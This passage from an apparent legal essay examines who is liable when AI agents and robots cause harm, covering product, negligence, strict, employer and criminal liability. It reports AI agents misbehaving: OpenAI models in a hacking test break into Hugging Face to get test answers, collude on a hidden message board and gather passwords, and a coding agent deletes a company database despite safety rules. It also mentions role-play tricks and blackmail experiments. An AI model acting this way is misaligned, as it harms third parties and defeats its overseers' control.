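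A robot is clearly a product, but the model that controls it may not be. American courts have typically treated software on its own as a service, according to Haykel. That may be changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it did not decide whether the chatbot was defective.

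The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product, even when it runs on a distant server. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after sale. A robot that reached the market earlier stays under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software.

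In Europe, the stranger would be less of a problem for Nadia, because the new directive does not let a maker pay less when a third party also contributed to the harm. A maker can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law rules that defence out. The defence would be weak here, since people have tricked language models with role-play for as long as the models have existed.

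The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Only human beings can claim. The companies that Claude broke into would therefore get nothing under it, and neither would Scott Shambaugh for the harm the agent MJ Rathbun did to his reputation.

A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue for negligence by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and dropped it in 2025, so a claim against a careless shop still depends on each country's own law.

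### Getting hold of the evidence

Any of these claims may depend on records that the companies hold. Under the new EU directive, someone who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
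- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

Even after full disclosure, the claimant may find it excessively difficult to prove her case because the technology is complex. If she can show that a defect is likely, the court must presume it, and it can presume the causal link in the same way. The company may rebut any of these presumptions. An injured person could therefore win without the weeks of reruns that Anthropic needed to study Mythos 5, and without anyone establishing why the robot acted as it did.

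China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI disputes in September 2026. Article 9 confirms that producers and sellers are liable for defective AI products. Under Article 17, people who can't obtain evidence for objective reasons may ask the court to collect it, and a court may do so on its own initiative where necessary. The mother in Xiangyang, who never received the robot's logs, could have made such a request if she had sued. The request would not have shifted the burden of proof. Zheng Fei, a law professor, told the People's Daily that China should explore shifting it in highly technical cases.

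American claimants can demand documents from the other side before trial. The difficulty is usually cost, because an expert who reads the logs and reruns the model could easily charge more than the claimant would recover for a broken wrist.

### The shop as employer

If a human sales assistant had shoved Nadia, she could probably have sued the shop without proving that its managers did anything wrong, because employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Motive can decide such cases because, under the traditional American rule, an employer pays for a deliberate assault only if the employee acted at least partly to serve the employer. A shop can therefore be liable for a guard who is rough with a suspected shoplifter, but not for one who punches a romantic rival.

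English judges have also struggled with whether motive matters. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court held the supermarket chain Morrisons liable for a petrol station attendant who beat up a customer, and said that his motive was irrelevant. In 2020 it held that Morrisons was not liable for an employee who leaked payroll data out of spite, and said that a personal vendetta did matter.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A robot is therefore not an employee and commits no wrong of its own, so the shop isn't liable for its actions in the way it would be for an employee's wrongs.

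If courts extended the doctrine to robots but kept its motive test, Nadia would have to prove whether the robot was guarding the shop's stock, playing a villain or following some aim of its own. She would do better if courts extended the employer's duty to pay and dropped the test.

When an employee is operating the AI agent, the ordinary rule on employers' liability still applies. Under Article 1191 of China's Civil Code, the employer pays and may recover the money from a worker who acted deliberately or with gross negligence. A company also can't avoid liability by treating its software as a separate person. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed Jake Moffatt about bereavement fares, and his claim for a discount failed. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate him.

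### Battery and defamation

Battery is intentional harmful or offensive contact. It doesn't require a wish to injure, so a practical joker can commit it. In the American case *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old moved a chair as a woman was about to sit down. The court held that he would be liable if he had been substantially certain that she would try to sit where the chair had been.

Nadia can't sue the robot. The manager never meant it to touch her, and being aware of a risk falls well short of being substantially certain of the result. The stranger is the only plausible defendant, if someone can find him and show that he expected a shove. In each case, the relevant intention is a person's. The robot's intention becomes relevant only if courts adopt something like Ayres and Balkin's proposal to presume that a program intends the foreseeable results of its acts.

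Liability for defamation also depends on what people knew. In the United States, if the robot had instead told the whole shop that Nadia was a thief, she would usually have to prove, as a private person, at least that the defendant was careless about the truth. A public figure would have to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. In 2025 a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's claim over ChatGPT's false report that someone had accused him of embezzlement. The only person who saw the report had not believed it. The judge also found insufficient evidence that OpenAI was at fault, and what ChatGPT meant was not an issue.

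This focus on people can have the odd result that an operator who reviews an agent's posts runs a greater legal risk than one who ignores them. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, denied having read the attack on Shambaugh before it appeared. If Shambaugh counted as a public figure, not having read it would help the operator, who could hardly have doubted statements they had never seen. The operator would lose that advantage if the court found that they had avoided the truth on purpose.

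### Tigers, dogs and robots

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm regardless of fault. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the standard example of a tiger, whose owner must pay for the injuries it causes even after taking precautions. Under the traditional rule in English and American law, a dog's owner is strictly liable only after learning that the dog has a dangerous tendency, though many American states now have stricter rules for bites.

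The animal's motive doesn't affect the owner's liability. A large dog that knocks visitors down in play can make its owner as liable as one that attacks them, provided the owner knew of the habit. By this analogy, Nadia's shop would have to pay, because the manager had seen the robot crash into the mugs while playing the pirate.

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a Harvard team's attempt to develop the animal comparison. The team sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether they have an accountable owner. It classes a city's advice chatbot as a Pomeranian, a system that drives a car as a pit bull, and a dangerous system without an accountable owner as a wolf. These categories are useful for deciding which systems need close regulation, but a person injured by a "wolf" has no owner to sue. No general rule yet treats AI agents as dangerous animals,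 so for now Nadia could use the analogy only to argue for a change in the law.

| Route | What Nadia must prove | Does the robot's motive matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Lack of care that caused the injury | No, but the cause of the shove affects what the shop should have foreseen |
| Defective product | A defect that caused the injury | No, but the explanation affects which kind of defect she must prove |
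| Employer's liability | A wrong by an employee at work | Only if courts treat the robot as an employee |
| Battery | A person's intention to make contact | No |
| Defamation | A false, damaging statement and usually a person's fault | No |
| Dangerous-animal rule | Ownership, injury and, for a dog, a known tendency | No |

### The American dispute of autumn 2026

The Trump administration wants to use existing liability law for much of AI regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But the legal experts in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) doubted that current law was strong enough and saw few precedents on who must pay for an agent's acts or how careful a developer has to be.

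The administration's position is also unclear. According to Tran's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (2026), the White House advised in March 2026 against letting states make a developer pay when someone else uses its model to break the law. Nadia's developer would argue that the stranger was a third party.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejects the idea that agents have wills of their own. He compared an agent to a hammer and said that "the man who wielded the hammer" should face the consequences (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). He also said that in many cases where companies claimed an agent had broken loose, audit trails would show that it had followed instructions.

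The legal point is sound, because a court can make someone pay without treating the agent as a person. The factual claim is too sweeping. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software firm, deleted the company's main database in about nine seconds despite explicit safety rules. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reasonably attributes the deletion to the access that people had left within the agent's reach, but nobody had told the agent to delete anything. The hammer comparison also doesn't identify who should pay Nadia when the stranger gave the order, the shop put the robot among its customers, and the developer trained the model.

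Ferguson's remarks are not law, as Brinsa points out, but his agency, the FTC, can act on them. It has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*.

### The bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want new liability rules. The most detailed proposal is the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley that would treat AI systems as products. A developer would be liable for careless design or inadequate warnings, and strictly liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, including under foreseeable misuse. The bill's definition of "design" includes unexpected behaviours, so a developer could not argue that a model's tendency to shove people was not part of its design. In a careless-design case, a court could infer a defect from the kind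 of accident that occurred.

Under this bill, operators would be liable only if they substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it, or if the developer was insolvent or out of the court's reach. Otherwise, the court would dismiss the claim against the shop. The stranger might be worse off, since the bill's term "deployer" covers anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes.

Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act deals only with hacking, where current law requires proof of intent. According to 葉 (2026) in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage, and developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that the agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further and would make developers pay even if they had taken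 reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

| Proposal | Who would pay | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers | Negligence, or strict liability for a defect | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
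| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers, for hacking | Knowledge for operators, negligence for developers | Introduced in the Senate, October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Strict liability | Draft, October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Liability for unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |

None of these proposals is law. Hawley's support for new rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

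### Negligence or strict liability

The economic case for strict liability goes back to Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose an average injury at Nadia's shop costs $50,000, and that software to stop the robot's arms costs $500 a year and cuts the annual risk of an injury from 5% to 1%. The software prevents $2,000 of expected harm a year, so a shop that does without it is careless, and a sensible shop buys it under either strict liability or negligence.

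A 1% risk remains, which amounts to $500 of expected harm a year. Under negligence the customers bear that harm, because the shop has been careful. If the robot earns the shop $300 a year after all its costs, the shop will keep it, although it does more harm than good. Under strict liability the shop would lose $200 a year on average and would get rid of the robot or find a safer one. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for AI agents if reasonable care can't remove the risk.

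The calculation leaves out the robot's benefits to everyone else. If customers get $400 a year of help from it that they don't pay for, it is worth keeping, but strict liability would still drive it out of use. This is a serious objection for general-purpose models, whose developers collect only part of the value they create. Kahn warns that strict liability might also push AI companies into their customers' businesses and curtail open-source development. A volunteer who gives a model away has no sales revenue to pay claims.

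Strict liability makes cases easier to prove, which matters a great deal when the companies hold the records. Nadia would still have to show that the robot caused her injury and, under a product liability law, that it was defective. An advantage of negligence trials is that they gradually establish a standard for what a careful operator does, which the robot-show business badly needs.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that avoids some of these problems by limiting strict liability to developers and to catastrophic harm. Operators and users would be exempt, and victims would not have to prove a defect. The bill would not help Nadia, because her wrist injury is not catastrophic harm.

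Strict liability seems the better rule for robots used around the public. A customer in a shop can't inspect the robot or negotiate over its settings, but the shop can choose another machine, put up a barrier and claim against the maker. The argument is weaker for agents that mainly produce text, because a company that had to pay for every false sentence, however careful it was, might withdraw a lot of useful information.

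### Insurance

A duty to pay does little for the injured person if the operator has no money. A shop with only $10,000 can't lose more than that, so the remaining 1% risk costs it $100 a year rather than $500, and the robot still looks profitable. China had about 153,000 businesses connected with robot rental in April 2026, according to the Legal Daily, and many are small. Strict liability without insurance would bankrupt some of them and still leave injured people unpaid.

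Compulsory insurance would deal with much of this problem. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then pursue whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. A similar rule for public robots would let Nadia pay her hospital bill while the companies argued over who was responsible.

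The market for such cover is young. In April 2026, the Chinese insurer PICC paid 5,976.87 yuan after a rented robot fell over, which the Legal Daily called the country's first payout on insurance for robots of this type. No bystander was injured. Most of the rental firms the newspaper interviewed did not know how to insure a robot. In the United States, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so a shop should check whether its ordinary policy covers a robot run by a language model.

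Liability policies also commonly exclude injuries that the insured intended, so an insurer might cite evidence that the robot meant to shove Nadia to deny coverage. That argument should fail because the insured is the shop, and its manager did not intend the injury, but clear policy wording would avoid the dispute.

Haykel considers replacing liability with no-fault compensation, as New Zealand did for accidental injuries in 1974. A public scheme there would pay for most of Nadia's treatment and up to 80% of her lost earnings, regardless of why the robot shoved her, and she generally could not sue for compensation. The shop would not have to pay her bills however careless it had been, so inspectors or prosecutors would have to give it a reason to switch the robot off.

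## Criminal liability: what can be punished without proof of intent

Prosecutors can pursue a careless company even when nobody sues it, but they have to prove more than an injured customer does, and prove it beyond reasonable doubt. For most serious crimes, they must prove both a prohibited act and mens rea, a mental state such as purpose, knowledge or recklessness. A failure to act counts as a prohibited act only where the law imposes a duty to act, as it does on a parent or a lifeguard.

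### The grades of mens rea

The Model Penal Code has four grades. Suppose a man sends out a delivery robot, and it runs over a woman and kills her.

- Purpose: he wants her dead and sends the robot to kill her.
- Knowledge: he only wants the parcel to arrive on time, but he is practically certain that the robot will run her over.
- Recklessness: he knows the brakes are failing and sends it anyway.
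- Negligence: he never thinks about the brakes, though any careful person would have checked them.

Under the Model Penal Code, killing someone purposely or knowingly is murder, killing recklessly is usually manslaughter, and killing negligently is negligent homicide. Some lesser offences, such as selling contaminated food in many places, require no mental state at all. Courts can therefore punish much unintended harm, but only where the offence does not require intent.

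Motive is usually irrelevant to guilt, so someone who breaks into a hospital's computers to expose bad care commits the same basic offence as someone who does it to read a neighbour's records. Hate crimes are the main exception. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the US Supreme Court upheld a longer sentence for a man who had chosen his victim by race. British law also defines terrorism partly by its aim of advancing a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, and American hacking law allows a heavier sentence for stealing information for profit.

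If a security robot hits only black visitors, the reason might be that its camera detects dark skin poorly. That would be a scandal, but it would not be a hate crime unless a person had used the robot to target victims by race.

### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out how much the models could do. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models exploited a flaw in the software that connected it to the outside. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them. About 700 agents took part, according to figures from the METR investigation cited in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026).

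At first OpenAI said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) named four causes: cheating to get a higher score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication between agents, and agents adopting goals from one another. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking because they wrongly thought the grader would also check how they had found it.

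An instruction started the episode but doesn't explain the intrusion. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and, without being asked, began collecting access and passwords for the group. That comes close to the agents having a goal of their own. Mistaken belief explains less here than it seemed to in the Claude cases, since one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then reminded itself of the goal.

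### What US hacking law requires

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its broadest offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information. Another clause covers people who recklessly cause damage. In *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's advice to clients, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) write that a prosecutor could use this clause against a company that disables a model's safeguards and leaves it with some connection to the internet.

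That reading is a problem because the recklessness in the clause concerns the damage, and the access that led to it must still be intentional. The software developer Laurie Voss makes this point in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* and concludes that hacking someone negligently is not possible (Voss, 2026).

*United States v. Morris* (1991), which Cohen and colleagues cite, supports Voss. Robert Morris released a program that spread across university and military computers without further direction. He didn't mean to cause the damage, but he had written the program to enter other people's machines. By contrast, nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted its models to enter Hugging Face's machines.

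Courts may not accept a company's argument that the agent, rather than the company, accessed the computer. According to *The Perp Walk* (Neely, 2026), an appeals court in a civil dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity treated the customer who had sent a shopping agent to Amazon's site as the one accessing it. OpenAI was developer, operator and user at once, so similar reasoning would attribute the access to OpenAI. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

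Ryan Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He told AFP, in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, that a defendant would have to be "at least reckless", which he explained as substantially certain that the crime would occur. That is closer to what the Model Penal Code calls knowledge, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone there was that certain. British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya asks in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* whether recklessly or negligently releasing a dangerous system should be an offence.

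### What followed for OpenAI

Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. It later decided not to sue, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for new law instead. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August under the state's consumer-protection laws, and Delaware's Department of Justice later served its own subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026).

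California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and deceived the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

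This is a civil suit, and its two main claims, public nuisance and deception, concern what OpenAI did and said. California doesn't have to prove why the agents attacked.

### The argument that nobody is guilty

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, pointed out that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face. When an agent does it, he wrote in an essay that AFP quotes, "the law treats it very differently, at least for now". Weil's own remedy is strict civil liability, but the same reasoning applies to crime:

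1. Hacking is a crime only if a legal person intends the access.
2. An AI agent is not a legal person.
3. Nobody at OpenAI intended the access.
4. A company can be guilty of hacking only through a guilty human.
5. So nobody is guilty, although a human who did what the agents did would be.

The comparison in the last line depends on what the agent believed, because a human tester who sincerely thought a target was part of the exercise might be able to plead a mistake of fact. To say that a human would have been guilty, we have to assume that the agent did not think its target was part of the exercise. That assumption is fairly safe for OpenAI's agents, but not for Mythos 5, which kept describing its targets as simulated.

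Voss finds it intolerable that nobody would have committed a crime if a bot he built to make as much money as possible robbed a bank. But he would commit a crime himself if he found out where the money came from and kept it. And when a tiger kills a zookeeper, nobody assumes that someone committed murder, even though the same act by a human would be a crime.

On the facts known so far, Weil's point holds for hacking, because the offence requires intentional access, but not for crime in general. If the agents had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had died, a prosecutor could have considered manslaughter without proving that anyone meant the agents to get in.

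### The agent as an innocent instrument

The doctrine of innocent agency is the oldest way to hold someone liable for a crime committed through an innocent person. If a woman poisons chocolates and has a child take them to his grandfather, who eats them and dies, she is guilty of murder and the child is not. In 2010 the Israeli law professor Gabriel Hallevy applied the doctrine to AI, with the programmer or user in the woman's place. Courts may not need the doctrine if an AI agent is only a tool, because a man who uses one to empty someone else's bank account has stolen the money himself.

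This doctrine works well when the AI acted on an instruction from someone who intended the crime. It also covers instructions disguised as role-play, as when a customer asks a security robot to play a bouncer because he wants another customer hurt. It can even cover a mistaken belief or a malfunction that someone deliberately caused. A man who alters a warehouse robot's map so that it runs over and kills his rival is guilty of murder, even though the robot registered the aisle as empty. But the doctrine requires a person who intended the crime, so it can't make OpenAI liable if OpenAI's account of events is true.

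### Natural and probable consequences

Hallevy's second route is based on a rule about accomplices. Suppose two men agree to burgle a house, and one of them hits the owner. In some American states, the other is also guilty of the assault if it was a natural and probable consequence of the burglary, even if he never wanted it. Hallevy would treat an agent like the violent partner. A fraudster who tells an agent to steal from a bank would be criminally liable for the blackmail it uses to get a password, if the blackmail was foreseeable.

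Hallevy also applies the rule to people who planned no crime. In his example, a military pilot tries to abandon a mission, and the plane's automatic pilot kills him as a threat to the mission. If the programmers should have foreseen this, they are guilty of an offence that requires only negligence.

This route applies whether the agent was pursuing a goal of its own or one of the other explanations is true, as long as the result was foreseeable. But the first version is harsh, because someone can be convicted of an intentional crime for failing to predict it. The Model Penal Code omits this rule, and the UK Supreme Court abandoned a similar one in *R v Jogee* in 2016. The second version requires a negligence offence to charge, and there isn't one for hacking.

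### Recklessness and negligence offences

Where such offences exist, they are the most useful route, because the fault is in what a person did or failed to do. A Californian driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after his Tesla, running on Autopilot, ran a red light in 2019 and killed two people. The case concerned his supervision of the car, so nobody had to establish why Autopilot didn't stop. The Code also makes it an offence to recklessly put someone in danger of death or serious injury, even if no one gets hurt. An operator who rehearsed spinning kicks next to small children might be guilty of that.

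All five explanations can fit these offences. As in a civil negligence claim, the explanation matters only for what the person could have foreseen.

OpenAI had several warnings. Some of its researchers helped write the ExploitGym paper in May, which reported that an earlier model captured 210 of the hidden answers, 90 of them through a flaw other than the assigned one. The paper also found that OpenAI's normal filters blocked every attempted attack. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. Testing resumed in July after a security incident. Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless to continue, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

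The best reply, which Voss reports, is that taking the brakes off a car for a crash test doesn't make the crash a crime. OpenAI had to turn the filters off to measure what the models could do, and it had tried to isolate them. But the comparison is fair only if the test is contained, and by July OpenAI had evidence of gaps in the isolation. It says the leaders who handled that month's incident did not know about the message board. Their knowledge matters because recklessness requires awareness, and the people who had seen the warning may not have been the people who restarted the tests.

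Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record who approved each reduction in safeguards and why. Such a record may show that the company took care, but it may also show a jury that a named manager knew the risk.

### Corporate crime

American courts have convicted companies of their employees' crimes since a 1909 Supreme Court ruling. The employee must have been acting within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. English law generally requires a guilty senior manager. Both systems require a guilty human, so they add little to the routes above when an AI agent causes the harm.

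The law professor Mihailis Diamantis would remove that requirement by counting an AI's conduct as the company's when the company controls the AI and benefits from it. Both conditions would be arguable in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which suggests the company may not have controlled them. A company also hardly benefits from a model that cheats on its safety tests.

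*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online forum post, goes further by proposing that where an offence requires intent, the court should ask whether the AI had it and then treat the company as having acted. This would close Weil's gap, but guilt would depend on the AI's intent, which is the hardest fact to prove.

Slabe proposes an offence modelled on a 2023 British law. Under that law, a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. For AI, the prosecutor would have to prove that the company had developed and deployed a system, and that the system had caused harm above a set threshold. Internal use would count as deployment. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

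Making a defendant prove its innocence is a serious step in criminal law. Slabe justifies this by arguing that the company has the evidence, and the disputes over robot logs and model transcripts support him. A bigger weakness is that, without a settled standard of care, early defendants would learn what counts as reasonable at their own criminal trials. The offence would also not cover a shop or a hobbyist running someone else's model, because it applies only to defendants who both developed and ran the system.

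| Route | What a prosecutor must prove about people | Explanations it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent instrument | Someone intended the crime | Instruction; role-play as a cover; a malfunction or mistaken belief that someone arranged |
| Natural and probable consequences | Involvement in a first crime, or negligence, and a foreseeable result | Any, if the result was foreseeable |
| Recklessness or negligence offence | Awareness of the risk, or a gross failure to notice it | Any, but only for harms that such an offence covers |
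| Corporate crime now | A guilty employee or manager | Whatever the employee's offence covers |
| Slabe's failure to prevent harm | That the company developed and deployed the system; the company must then prove its precautions | Any |

### Operational Agency

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose using an AI's observable features as evidence about the people behind it, without giving the AI legal status. They treat its goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict results as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for care. A diagram then links the AI to its developer, operator and user so a court can divide the fault.

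In one example, a user asks a program called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot sends out other bots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user asked for nothing illegal, and the bots can't be defendants, so a court would examine how CreatorBot pursues goals and what its designers did to keep it within the law.

The safety part of this method is useful because engineers choose the safeguards and a court can compare them with those others use. The goal part is much weaker in a criminal trial. OpenAI's agents were extremely goal-directed, but that shows only that OpenAI built a persistent system, not that anyone there wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. The method's five case studies include car crashes, biased hiring and price-fixing, where civil claims can succeed on less proof.

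### Agents that hire people

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) reverses the usual picture of innocent agency by treating the human as the AI's instrument. AI agents can already hire people for physical tasks on the website RentAHuman. One agent advertised for somebody to bring a cold Pepsi to its user outside a club in Barcelona. An agent could just as easily hire a courier to collect a painting from a house, and the courier might not know that the agent was stealing it.

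Krook considers three situations: a user with a lawful aim whose agent pursues it by criminal means, an anonymous user whose intentions are unknown, and a user who orders a crime from a team of agents that then hire people. Only the last has an obvious culprit. In the first, the courier who carries out the agent's plan lacks a guilty mind, the user asked for nothing illegal, and the agent that made the plan isn't a legal person.

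Krook compares the agent to an accessory, someone who helps or encourages another person's crime. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. When he had told his chatbot companion that he was an assassin, it replied "I'm impressed", and it called his plan wise. Krook thinks a human who wrote this would probably have been guilty too. That depends on why the human wrote it, because an accessory must intend to help or encourage the crime. A friend who thought the two of them were making up a story would not be guilty, and a companion chatbot is in something like that position most of the time.

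Krook would punish people who knowingly get around an AI's safeguards, which is sound and would cover many cases where users trick an AI through role-play. Krook would also make users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, which is too severe on couriers. Under existing law, courts can already convict a courier who suspects a theft and deliberately avoids asking about it, and it would be wrong to convict one who had no reason to suspect anything.

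### Punishing the AI itself

Hallevy also argued that an AI could itself be guilty of an offence if it met the requirements. In 2020, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor divided the issue into three questions: whether an AI can perform a criminal act, whether it can have the required mental state, and whether it has the capacities that make someone responsible. A system might meet the first two conditions but not the third, as a young child can.

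In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch concluded that punishing AI wasn't worth the enormous changes to the law it would require. They thought smaller changes to criminal law, together with more civil liability, would bring most of the benefit. They reached this conclusion after making the best case they could for punishment. They argued that the law can already convict companies, which have no feelings, and that convicting an AI would publicly condemn what it did, which might matter to its victims. The prospect of losing a valuable system could also deter its owners.

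An AI agent is hard to punish. It usually has no money to pay a fine. Deleting it might hurt its owner, but OpenAI had already deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face attack, a research prototype it never planned to release. Deletion also destroys evidence. The threat of punishment deters only an agent that cares about avoiding it, and the blackmail experiments suggest that such an agent might resist or hide what it does.

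Punishing an AI could also shield people from blame. A company could delete a model, claim that justice had been done and keep using the same test network. Talking about agents as if they were people may already have a similar but milder effect. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described OpenAI's agents as several "civilizations", critics complained that this drew attention away from the company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The columnist saw their point but thought the comparison helped the public understand the danger.

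The case for punishing an AI agent is strongest when no owner could use it to avoid blame. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, imagines an agent called Lucy that has copied itself to a rented server and controls its own money. A court could at least fine Lucy, but the authorities can seize money and stop a dangerous program without a conviction. In 2015 Swiss police seized an art collective's shopping bot, which had spent its weekly allowance of $100 in bitcoin on random goods from illegal online markets, including ten ecstasy pills. Three months later they returned everything except the drugs and charged nobody.
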